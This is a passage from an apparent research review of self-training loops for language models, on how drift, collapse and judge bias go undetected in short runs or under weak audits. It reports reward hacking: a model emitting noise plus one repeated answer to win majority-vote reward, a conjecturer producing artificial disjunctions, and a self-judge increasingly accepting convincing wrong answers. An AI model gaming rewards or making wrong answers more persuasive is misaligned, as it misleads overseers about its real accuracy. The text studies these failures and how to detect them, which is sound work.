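A test score can show a threshold even when the model itself did not change suddenly. Kaplan fine-tuned separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. The model can answer directly or reason first. The table shows how many points the share of acceptable answers on the self-interest test fell, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

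| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, no fall was large enough to detect at harmful shares up to 75%. The same weights did steadily worse as the share rose when reasoning was off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily with the share, so the underlying change was gradual and reasoning had kept most of it out of the answers.

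Kaplan's experiment shows that a flat early curve can depend on how researchers test the model. Kaplan varied the amount of harmful data and ran no self-training loop, so the experiment does not show that thresholds occur across rounds. Someone auditing a loop could test each checkpoint with reasoning on and off, which might show gradual change where testing in only one mode suggests a threshold.

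### Comparing each model with the last

Comparing each new model with the one before it, and rejecting any that is much worse, can completely fail to catch slow drift. In the compounding pattern, the largest change in thirty rounds is the last one, at 3.2 points. A rule that accepts any loss below 4 points would accept every round, even with perfect measurement, while the total loss grew to 33 points. A statistical test could easily miss any single round's change too, because with 800 reused prompts, a change between two models must be about 5 points to be detected reliably.

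Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Each new drug can be worse than the last by up to a set margin, so a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. An update passed if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

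The simulated manufacturer alternated between updates that lowered sensitivity and updates that lowered specificity, each time by 2.5 points, while raising the other measure by 1.25 points. Each update was acceptable under the rule, but every pair left the software 1.25 points worse on both measures. When the regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values. Policies that required every update to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions limited the decline.

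Comparing only with the first version has a different weakness, because a model that has improved a great deal can lose most of its gains and still beat that version. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for fifteen periods and then alternately worsened and improved. The rule that compared them only with the original did about as badly as approving everything. A comparison with the first model measures total drift, but catching lost progress requires comparisons with the versions in between.

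Frequent testing also gives chance more opportunities. If thirty useless changes each face an independent test with a 5% error rate, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose sharing one error budget among all the tests. With a total budget δ, the k-th test has an error rate of

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

For a budget of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests are run. The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement then stays below δ. The proof requires every test to remain valid after earlier results have influenced which change is tested next. Using fresh evidence for each test is one way to meet that condition.

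The researchers tried this on a small numerical problem where they knew the true effect of every change. When the system accepted changes after only a quick check on eight examples, 76.5% of the forty-round runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but they needed about nine times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each change also avoided every error here, so the result supports careful confirmation in general more than sharing an error budget.

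In simulated runs with other settings, the budget did reduce errors, but it also rejected more useful changes. The guarantee covers only the score that the loop tests. If every round tests only mathematics, honesty could decline without using any of the budget.

### Measuring drift from the first model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure each round against the original model, so small changes cannot disappear through a moving comparison. Their system, published in March 2026, calculates a Goal Drift Index:

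G = 0.38·M + 0.29·P + 0.21·F + 0.12·V.

M is the distance in meaning between the first answer and the current one, calculated using numerical summaries of the two texts. P compares the overall distribution of recent answers with the original distribution. F measures changes in format, such as length and the number of lines, and V measures changes in vocabulary. The loop stops if G exceeds 0.44, or if the answers stop improving, break too many explicit rules or seem likely to get worse.

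Sahoo and colleagues applied this to 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks, with up to twenty rounds on each. The "improved model" in each round came from a new prompt with feedback on the last answer, so the experiment tested repeated revision rather than repeated training. On average, the index rose at first, levelled off by round three to five and stayed below the threshold.

That resembles the self-limiting pattern, but it is hard to tell how many tasks ran long enough to test it, because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. If the higher figure is correct, most answers had stopped improving after about eight rounds. The threshold came from 18 tasks that the researchers followed for only three rounds, which is the kind of short run whose limits are in question.

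The index detects change, whether good or bad. A model moves away from its first answer both when it corrects a mistake and when it introduces one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, answers more than doubled in length over three models, which would bring the length part of F to its maximum even if the longer answers were better. But changing "this drug is safe" to "this drug is not safe" would probably barely affect the index, because it adds only one word.

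The index measures how much a model has changed, which doesn't establish whether it is honest. On the truthfulness tasks, the index averaged 0.35, well below the threshold, but separate checks recorded 170 broken rules, 91 of them fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index is useful only if the original model behaves acceptably, that a system could evade it, and that explicit rules miss any value nobody has written down. Auditors can therefore use the index to decide when to look more closely, but they still need to test for the properties they care about.

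The paper's appendix contains an equation much like the one at the start of this discussion. In it, each round carries forward a fraction L of the existing drift. Drift settles at a fixed level if L is below 1 but can grow without limit otherwise. The proof that total drift has an upper bound assumes that a round causes little drift if it barely changes quality. A loop that gains little on its benchmark while becoming much less honest would violate that assumption, and an audit needs to catch such loops.

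The appendix also concludes that drift grows only with the square root of the number of rounds when quality changes average zero. That does not follow from the proof, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. Their sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds even when gains and losses cancel.

### A proof that the starting point matters less

Mathematical results on repeated self-training seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. In their version of self-rewarding, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the answers the model is already more likely to give get higher rewards.

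They define confidence as the probability a model gives its own most likely answer. After T rounds with n pairs of answers each, the chance that confidence on a random prompt is no higher than 1 − δ is at most about

[1/(γδ√n)] · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ is large when the starting model has low confidence in its answers, c is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, and γ measures how far the most likely answer stays ahead of the second most likely. Only the last term depends on the starting model. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, for example, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

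The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of its training, and that c and γ stay above zero throughout the run. The second assumption covers rounds that have not happened yet, so nobody can confirm it from the first few. It also weakens the result, because c includes the starting model's confidence and √κ₀ can therefore never exceed 1/√c. This means the term that fades is never larger than the one that remains, so any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

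More importantly, the theorem does not cover drift in values, or even accuracy. A model that confidently gives false answers counts as a success. The ideal update takes the probability of each answer, raises it to a power greater than 1, and rescales the results. This makes the model more certain without changing which answers it ranks highest, so if the starting model's most likely answer is false or dishonest, the final model's will be too.

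Yuan and colleagues used written verdicts as rewards, so their loop could in principle change which answer the model prefers. This means that the model could improve or drift, and that the theorem doesn't apply to their loop.

### A proof that there is a best number of rounds

In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) prove that error can fall for several rounds and then rise. They study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from noisy data, and each later model learns from the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs.

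The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, that each round's inputs are independent of the others, that there are more features than examples, and that noise enters only at the start. Every round then removes some of that noise, but it also loses some of the real pattern. In the simplest case, where one feature direction is stronger than the rest and carries all the useful information, the expected error after t rounds is Bₜ + Vₜ, with

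Bₜ = r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹]²

and

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τr² · s²ᵗ⁺¹/(s + τ)²ᵗ⁺².

Bₜ is the error from forgetting the pattern, and Vₜ is the remaining error from noise. The strength of the useful direction is s, the size of the true effect is r, and τ is the number of features per example, minus 1. The starting noise error V₀ is σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the original data.

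With s = 25 and r, τ and σ² all equal to 1, the error starts at 1.07 and falls to 0.69 in the first round and 0.62 in the second. It rises to 0.71 in the third, passes its starting value in the fifth, and reaches about 12 after thirty rounds. Someone who stopped after two rounds would see only improvement, and even after three the error would still be well below its starting value.

The turning point depends on the data. If all directions are equally strong, the U-shaped curve disappears. If the useful direction is extremely strong, the model barely forgets it. The researchers also found a U-shaped curve when they repeatedly trained an image classifier on its own labels with moderate initial noise. With more noise, the error kept falling for longer. These experiments make the result more credible outside linear regression, but they don't show which round would be best for a language model.

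Wu, Yang and Sun prove that weak features disappear sooner than strong ones. With τ = 1, a direction of strength 25 keeps 96% of its remaining signal in each round, while one of strength 2 keeps 67%. A safety behaviour that the model rarely uses might be lost in a similar way, but this is an analogy, since the theorem is about prediction error and not values. The theorem also doesn't include a judge that selects the answers, and selection could either protect such a behaviour or remove it faster.

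The proofs about confidence and prediction error are therefore compatible. A model could become more certain of its answers in every round while those answers became less accurate.

### A theory that does address safety

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, analyse systems of AI agents that learn only from their own outputs. They represent safe behaviour as an ideal distribution of answers, π*, and prove that the information the system Θ holds about it cannot increase without outside input:

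I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The inequality allows the information to stay the same forever, so it does not by itself prove that safety declines. A frozen judge trained on human preferences could also bring in outside information, in which case the result would not apply.

To show that safety can decline, Wang and colleagues must also assume that a safe behaviour becomes less likely if a round's training data contains neither it nor anything similar. Rare behaviours are often missing by chance. If one appears in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, a round of 4,000 examples will omit it with probability (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 67%. Each omission makes the behaviour rarer and the next omission more likely, so the loss compounds.

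Of the three theories, this one comes closest to proving that drift in safety compounds. It does not prove the paper's broader claim that an isolated system cannot keep improving and stay safe, because training on other material may preserve a behaviour that the data happen to omit. The theory also does not specify the size of each loss, so the decline could take anywhere from a few rounds to thousands.

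## What happened when experiments ran past the usual stopping point?

Some loops kept improving when researchers ran them for longer. Others fell below their starting model's performance, and most of these had seemed to be working well early on. The evidence is a handful of experiments from 2025 and 2026, and most of the long runs used a single model, with no reported repeats. These runs show what can happen in later rounds, but not how often.

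### Questions that get worse

R-Zero, a 2025 method and a common baseline for newer loops, trains two copies of one model in turn. The questioner writes mathematics problems and the solver answers each one several times. The solver's majority answer serves as the answer key. The questioner earns the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the majority, which is where the solver is least certain. The solver then trains only on questions where between 30% and 80% of its answers match, which should remove those that are too easy or too hard.

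Researchers have usually compared self-training loops like R-Zero over five rounds. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 before the first round to 49.10 in round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten, more than 11 points below where it started.

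To find out why, the researchers sampled 200 questions from each of the first five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check whether each was valid. An invalid question might omit a condition or contradict itself. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

The filter made this worse. Only 27.64% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid. A question with no right answer tends to split the solver's answers, so it looks like a good question of medium difficulty. The two percentages imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

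The questions also became repetitive. Between rounds one and five, the five most common types grew from 17% to 69% of all questions. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it detects it by comparing wording, and the questioner kept producing the same problem with new phrasing or numbers. In round five, the wording test split the most common type into 22 separate groups, which weakened the penalty.

Li and colleagues then tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They trained one copy of the base model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and a second copy on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The two copies did about equally well at first, but their scores later diverged. The copy trained on the original questions finished at 46.54, barely above the untrained model, while the copy trained on the repaired set finished at 49.91.

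Invalid questions therefore lowered the score by about 3.4 points in one stage of training, while R-Zero lost 14.5 points between its peak and round ten. Part of the difference may come from damage that accumulates over rounds, which would not show up in a single stage that starts from a fresh model. Wrong labels are another likely cause. In round ten, 49% of the questions were valid, somewhat more than in round five, but the solver's most common answer, which served as the label, was correct on only 2.06% of the valid ones, so even valid questions were teaching the solver wrong answers.

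A team that stopped R-Zero after three rounds and looked only at benchmarks would have seen it at its best. Checking the questions would probably have revealed that fewer of them were valid. If the share of valid questions fell at an even pace from 76.5%, it was about 58% in round three. With 200 questions a round, that drop is about four standard errors.

### When the questions also look normal

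Checking the questions does not always give such an early warning. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, describe Marvo, a loop for models that examine images with software tools. A challenger looks at an unlabelled image and writes a multiple-choice question with an answer. A solver then tries to answer it, with and without the tools, and the challenger's reward is

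r = (accuracy with tools) − (accuracy without tools).

The reward is high for questions that the solver can answer only by using the tools, for example by zooming in on small print. Before the solver trains, the loop discards questions that the solver always or never answers correctly.

The usual run lasted three rounds, each with 10 training steps for the challenger and 20 for the solver. The overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 36.6 to 40.1 after the first round, 41.6 after the second and 43.7 after the third. The third round added more than the second, so there was no sign of a plateau.

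Yang and colleagues then continued to round eight. They also had another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the challenger's questions, and counted how often its answer matched the challenger's. The last row of the table shows this match rate, and the other rows show benchmark scores. All values are percentages.

| Measure | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (visual mathematics) | 63.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
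| MathVision-Mini (visual mathematics) | 27.3 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| V* (small details in large images) | 77.5 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| TIR-Bench (tasks that need tools) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| Accuracy of the challenger's questions | 58.7 | below 47 | below 47 | 43.6 |

Three of the four benchmarks peaked in round five or six, but WeMath was highest in round eight, contrary to Yang and colleagues' statement that every benchmark peaked by round six. The average of the four fell from 47.4 to 45.9 between rounds five and eight, a much smaller decline than R-Zero's. V* has only 191 questions, so its scores have a standard error of about 3 points, and part of its fall may be due to chance.

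The accuracy of the questions changed far more than the benchmarks did. It was 68.5% in round one and moved between about 62% and 67% through round four, with no steady decline. In round four it was 67.1% on 1,280 questions, indistinguishable from round one. It then fell 8.4 points in a single round, while most of the benchmarks were at or near their best. The drop gave at most a round or two of warning, and a three-round audit of the questions would have shown no clear trend.

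The true decline may be smaller than measured, because the challenger's questions became more complex over time and Qwen3.8-27B may have made more mistakes on them. But a decline fits the way the loop works. The challenger supplies the answer key, and a wrong key survives the filter whenever the solver sometimes agrees with it. As both models pick up the same errors, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

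In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the solver a simple zoom tool instead of the ability to write code. Its V* score rose from 84.29% to 91.10% over five rounds. This run ended before the point at which the longer run declined, so it doesn't show whether the gain would have lasted.

### Agreement without accuracy

In both of these loops, the questions change as well as the answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, May 2025) had already shown that a loop can collapse even when people wrote all the questions. The researchers used DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, but withheld the answers. Each step was a complete round, in which a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answered 16 problems 32 times each and the researchers updated its weights once, rewarding the answers that matched the majority.

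Earlier work with majority votes had usually stopped after one or a few rounds of training. In a longer run, the model's accuracy on three competitions at first rose about as fast as in a comparison run with the real answers. It roughly doubled, peaked between 400 and 600 steps, and then collapsed, while the comparison run kept improving. A full pass through the problems takes about 1,087 steps, so the decline began around halfway through the first pass, before the model had seen any problem twice.

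As accuracy fell, the loop's own reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If all 32 answers are identical, they all match the majority, so the model earns the highest possible reward without solving the problem. Early in training, solving the problems is a good way to make the answers agree, but with enough training the model finds that repeating one answer is easier.

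Reward jumped at the same time as accuracy fell, so the jump could confirm a collapse but not predict one. A small set of problems with known answers was more useful: by holding out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, the researchers could identify a stopping point close to the best one for every other test. But this set also shows a decline only after it has begun, and once a team has used the set to decide when to stop, it is no longer an independent check on the result.

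How long a model could train before collapsing depended on the data. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, the model collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model trained for three passes without collapsing. Those three passes take about as many steps as one pass through the full set, and roughly twice as many as the original run took to peak.

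Freezing the labels also helped. Training remained stable and reached similar accuracy when the original model's votes, collected once before training, served as the answer key throughout. Many of the labels were wrong, but the policy could not change them. This suggests that letting the votes change during training did more harm than the initial errors.

### Collapse with a checkable reward

Invalid questions and false majorities both corrupt the reward. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, June 2026) tests whether a loop with a reliable reward is safe, using programming problems. A program runs the model's code and gives a reward of 1 if it works and 0 otherwise. No model acts as judge, and the training problems come from a fixed collection.

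In a 200-step run with Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. A team that stopped at step 50 would have reported that self-training more than tripled the model's success rate.

That curve comes from a single run, and other runs had different timing. In another experiment with the same model and training method, the score reached 100% but had fallen to 6% by step 50, when the longer run was near its best. Each stage used 50 training problems and 30 evaluation problems, so individual scores are noisy and the exact peaks deserve little weight.

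Lin's repeated runs are better evidence, although their collapses are smaller. Five chains of training, each with different random choices, each ran for ten stages of 20 steps, and every stage started from the weights produced by the previous one. On average, the score peaked at 34.3% during a stage and was 16.6% at the end of it. Part of this gap is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. But the chains also ended at 11.8% on average, less than half of the untrained model's 25%, and that comparison doesn't depend on picking a peak.

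Those chains did show an early warning sign, as their average score had fallen to 11% after the third stage. It then rose to 23% by the sixth before falling again, so a team that looked only at stages three to six would have concluded that the loop was improving quickly.

Lin tried several remedies:

- A penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model seemed to make things worse. With it, three successive stages of 50 steps all ended at 10% or less. Lin's explanation is that each stage took the damaged model from the last one as its reference.
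- GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, raised the final score of the chains to 20.7%. The average drop within a stage barely changed, from 17.6 points to 16.5.
- Ending each stage three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked, and carrying the best checkpoint forward, raised the final score to 22.2% across three chains.

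None of these averages exceeds the untrained model's 25%. Combining GRPO with early stopping, two safeguards chosen to prevent collapse, worked in two of three chains. The third reached 64.8% in its seventh stage and was still above 30% after its ninth, but unexpectedly fell to zero in the tenth.

In another test, Lin trained checkpoints from the 200-step run for 20 more steps each. The results show that a model's current score can be a poor guide to its condition.

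| Checkpoint | Score at the start | Score after 20 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 63% | 81% |
| Step 100 | 31% | 77% |
| Step 150 | 41% | 0% |

The checkpoint from step 150 started with a higher score than the one from step 100, but only the earlier one recovered. There was only one run from each checkpoint, so this could be luck. If it is not, the model lost something between steps 100 and 150 that its score did not measure. Lin suggests that continued training narrows the model's behaviour around a few rewarded patterns and overwrites its broader knowledge of programming, although the experiment does not test this directly.

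A correct reward therefore does not guarantee a stable loop, because it can identify which of the model's programs work without protecting the abilities the model needs to write different ones.

### Runs that kept improving

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) kept improving throughout a run twice its usual length. A challenger reads Wikipedia articles and writes open-ended tasks about them, such as planning or summarizing. A solver can't see the article and has to search for the information. A frozen copy of the original model writes marking criteria from the article and grades the answers. The challenger's reward is highest when the average grade is 0.5, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves.

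The usual run was three rounds, with 20 steps for each of the two trained models. Kwan and colleagues extended it to six rounds for Qwen3-8B and had a separate model from OpenAI grade the results on eight benchmarks. The average score started at 37.7 and rose to 39.7, 41.9, 43.1, 43.9, 44.4 and 44.8 over the six rounds. After the second round, each gain was smaller than the last, falling to 0.4 points in the sixth. The first three rounds accounted for 5.4 of the 7.1 points gained, so the short run gave an accurate picture of the longer one.

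The challenger had to keep training for this to work. When the researchers froze it after the first round, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 in the full method. The average grade on the frozen challenger's tasks rose to 0.71, which means they had become too easy for the solver, and the loop plateaued as a result.

SCOPE also relies on two safeguards whose importance became clear only in the third round. One discards tasks that are too vague or barely related to the article. The other reduces the reward for long answers, which the judge tends to favour. Kwan and colleagues removed each in turn. For two rounds, both reduced versions did about as well as the full method. In the third, the full method reached 43.1, while the version without the task check fell to 37.4 and the one without the length penalty fell to 32.8, both below the untrained model.

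Li and colleagues found something similar with R-Quest, their improved version of R-Zero. Before the loop starts, they train the solver to recognize invalid questions, and the questioner then loses reward for writing them. To prevent repetition, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any is of the same type. If a share p of the batch is of that type, the question passes with a probability of about

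(1 − p)⁸,

which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. A common type of question therefore becomes much less rewarding than a rare one.

R-Quest had its best score, 51.92, in round ten, and it beat R-Zero's peak in every round. Removing the check for invalid questions lowered its best score over five rounds by only 1.4 points, from 51.64 to 50.27, but when Li and colleagues ran that version for ten rounds, it collapsed. Without the check for repetition, scores declined more gradually and stayed above the untrained model's.

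Some of R-Quest's stability comes from outside help. In every round, the solver trains on examples of invalid questions that came from five rounds of R-Zero and were labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. Li and colleagues could build this protection because they had already seen how R-Zero failed.

HSIR also kept improving beyond three rounds, through the fifth, while the performance of two older self-training methods, STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) and ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues), began to decline.

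### Two hundred rounds of self-play

The longest of these runs is Self-Guided Self-Play, which Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, published in April. The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take different roles:

- The Conjecturer receives a statement that the system has not yet proved and writes a related but easier one.
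- The Solver makes eight attempts to prove each original statement and each new one, and Lean checks them.
- The Guide scores each new statement for its relevance to the original and for its clarity.

The Solver and the Conjecturer train in every round, while the Guide stays frozen. For a new statement that the Solver proves in a share s of its attempts, the Conjecturer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

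R_solve is 1 − s, so harder statements earn more, but it drops to zero if the Solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide's part is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the statement contains unnecessary assumptions. If complexity is 3 or 4, R_guide is zero. Because the two parts are multiplied, a statement earns nothing if its conclusion is too complex or if the Solver never proves it, however good it is otherwise.

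After 200 rounds, the system had proved more of the statements than a related 671-billion-parameter model could prove with four attempts at each. The Solver's success rate with eight fresh attempts also rose steadily. This second measure matters because the main score counts every statement the Solver has ever proved, so it can never fall. If the Solver lost the ability to prove most of those statements, the main score would show only a plateau.

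Bailey and colleagues then ran the loop without the Guide's score, which left the Conjecturer trained only to write statements that the Solver could prove, but not easily. Eventually, over 80% of its new statements were long chains of alternatives ("A or B or C"), compared with less than 10% of the originals. Such a chain is true if any one of its parts is true, so it can look complicated and still have a proof. The conclusions of the new statements also grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

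The Conjecturer supplied the Solver with more usable training problems than it did under the Guide, which was a success by the loop's own standards. But those problems did little to help the Solver prove the original statements.

The version with the Guide had proved more of the original statements at every point in training, but the problems began to degrade only after about four million generated outputs. The full run averaged roughly 31,000 to 35,000 outputs a round, which puts the start of the degradation somewhere between rounds 115 and 130. By this estimate, even a run of 100 rounds would have missed it. Bailey and colleagues write that they saw the degradation only because they ran self-play for longer than earlier researchers had.

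The damage was small compared with R-Zero's. The version without the Guide still proved far more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning, and curves fitted to the two runs level off at 65.5% and 67.1%. A loop can therefore produce mostly artificial problems with little effect on its main score.

The Guide, like R-Quest's check for invalid questions, was a response to earlier failures. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run first, read the problems it produced, and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to problems with the faults they had found. The instructions specifically mention statements with many alternatives. The low share of such statements in the final run therefore shows that the instructions worked, but it does not rule out other kinds of artificial problem that nobody listed. The higher number of proofs is stronger evidence that the Guide helped.

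### More computing power on a plateau

A longer run can also end in a plateau that more computing power does not overcome. Bailey and colleagues trained the same model on the original statements alone, with ordinary reinforcement learning. After four million proof attempts, about 1,200 per statement, it had never proved 1,346 of the 3,323 statements. As in STaR, the model could not learn from the problems it failed to solve.

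Self-Guided Self-Play eventually proved almost 10% of those 1,346. It used twice as many outputs in total, but it had made steady progress on the 1,346 from the beginning, so the larger budget probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Only some kinds of new problems helped. Without the Guide or access to the unproved originals, the Conjecturer wrote many statements that were difficult for the Solver, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. With a frozen Conjecturer, the system did somewhat better until the Solver had mastered most of what the Conjecturer could write.

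The training method could also stop the loop from learning. When trained with CISPO, the Solver gave such uniform answers that it proved most statements either every time or never. The Conjecturer earns no reward for either outcome, so it stopped learning, and the full system ended up no better than CISPO alone. In each of these cases, the loop had too few useful problems or too little variety in its answers, and a longer run would not have fixed this.

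### What a short run would have shown

The table sorts the failures by what a team could have known after three rounds. Majority voting and Lin's 200-step run have no long rounds, so the table uses their first 50 steps.

| Visible early? | Run | Early picture | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, by round three | SCOPE without either safeguard | Normal for two rounds, then below the untrained model in the third | Not continued |
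| Yes, by round three | Lin's chains of 20-step stages | Average of 11% after the third stage, against 25% before training | 11.8% after ten stages |
| Only in an unreported measure | R-Zero | Best benchmark score in round three, while the share of valid questions was probably already falling | 14.5 points below its peak by round ten |
| No | Marvo | Rising benchmarks, no steady decline in question accuracy | Question accuracy fell from round five, most benchmarks from round six or seven |
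| No | Majority voting on DAPO | About as good as training with real answers | Collapse after 400 to 600 steps |
| No | Lin's 200-step run | Rise from 25% to 81% | Almost zero by step 200 |
| No | Self-Guided Self-Play without the Guide | Slightly fewer proofs, normal problems | Mostly artificial problems after about round 115 to 130 |

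## Can the judge inside the loop conceal the drift?

A longer run exposes drift only if the measurement can detect it. When a model judges its own answers, the scores it gives can rise from the first round even if the answers don't improve. An outside grader may make many of the same mistakes as the model and so miss the drift too.

### A gap that opens in the first round

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics. In each round, the model answered 128 questions four times each and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou then used DPO to train it for up to 96 steps to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. For the audit, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 separate questions against an answer key.

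Averaged over three runs, the share of the model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% after one round, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Checking even 50 answers against the key would have shown that the model was far from mastering the material, though someone watching only the judge would have thought it nearly had. The same check would have revealed the problem before training began, since the untrained model already accepted more than three times as many answers as it got right.

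Zhou then extended the run to five rounds. The judge's pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat, so the extra rounds showed little that the first had not. Someone who saw only the judge's score would have thought the loop had succeeded and reached a plateau.

A control run points to the judge as the cause. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the key and changed nothing else, the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. In the matching run that used the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not improve.

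The judge shares its weights with the policy, so it might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were also shorter than before, so padding does not explain the increase.

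The size of the gap depends on how often the policy is right. If A is its accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers it rejects, then

gap = (1 − A)·F − A·M.

For the untrained model, this is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 percentage points. The gap can never exceed 1 − A, so a judge can overstate accuracy only slightly when the policy is usually right. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format without its usual reasoning. In a run with reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was under 9 points. The headline gap of 74 points therefore describes a model on a task it usually fails, and is probably not typical.

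Chance also affects the result. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no gain in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise, so a single run could have made the method look safe.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to audit with a different model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a formula for how far this helps. They split a judge's score into true quality, a systematic bias b and random noise, and assume that the outside grader shares a fraction λ of the bias. On average,

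audited gain − true gain = λ × (b at the end − b at the start).

If λ is 0, the grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's, and the audit is right on average. If λ is 1, the audit is no better than using the judge itself. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so a larger audit gives a more precise result but does not reduce any bias.

Zhou had several other models grade the same answers, which lets us estimate λ. The acceptance rates below come from one of the three runs. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming that accuracy in that run matched the average of all three.

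| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Apparent gain in accuracy, in points | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 0% | −0.7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 4.8 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 12.1 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 15.2 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B, the loop's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 20.2 | 1 |

The judge's bias grew by 20.9 points. Gemma shared about 61% of that increase, so a Gemma audit would have overstated the gain by 12.8 points, making a loss of 0.7 look like a gain of 12.1. With the same growth in bias, accuracy could have fallen by almost 13 points before a Gemma audit showed any loss. The values of λ apply only to this loop and these questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the same model may share less of the bias when given a different prompt.

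Combining graders was of limited help. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only when all three agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Changing the procedure worked much better. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem before scoring, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge solved about 93% of the problems when working alone, so false acceptances could not exceed about 7%. Using these verdicts as the reward also prevented the inflation, though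 accuracy still did not improve.

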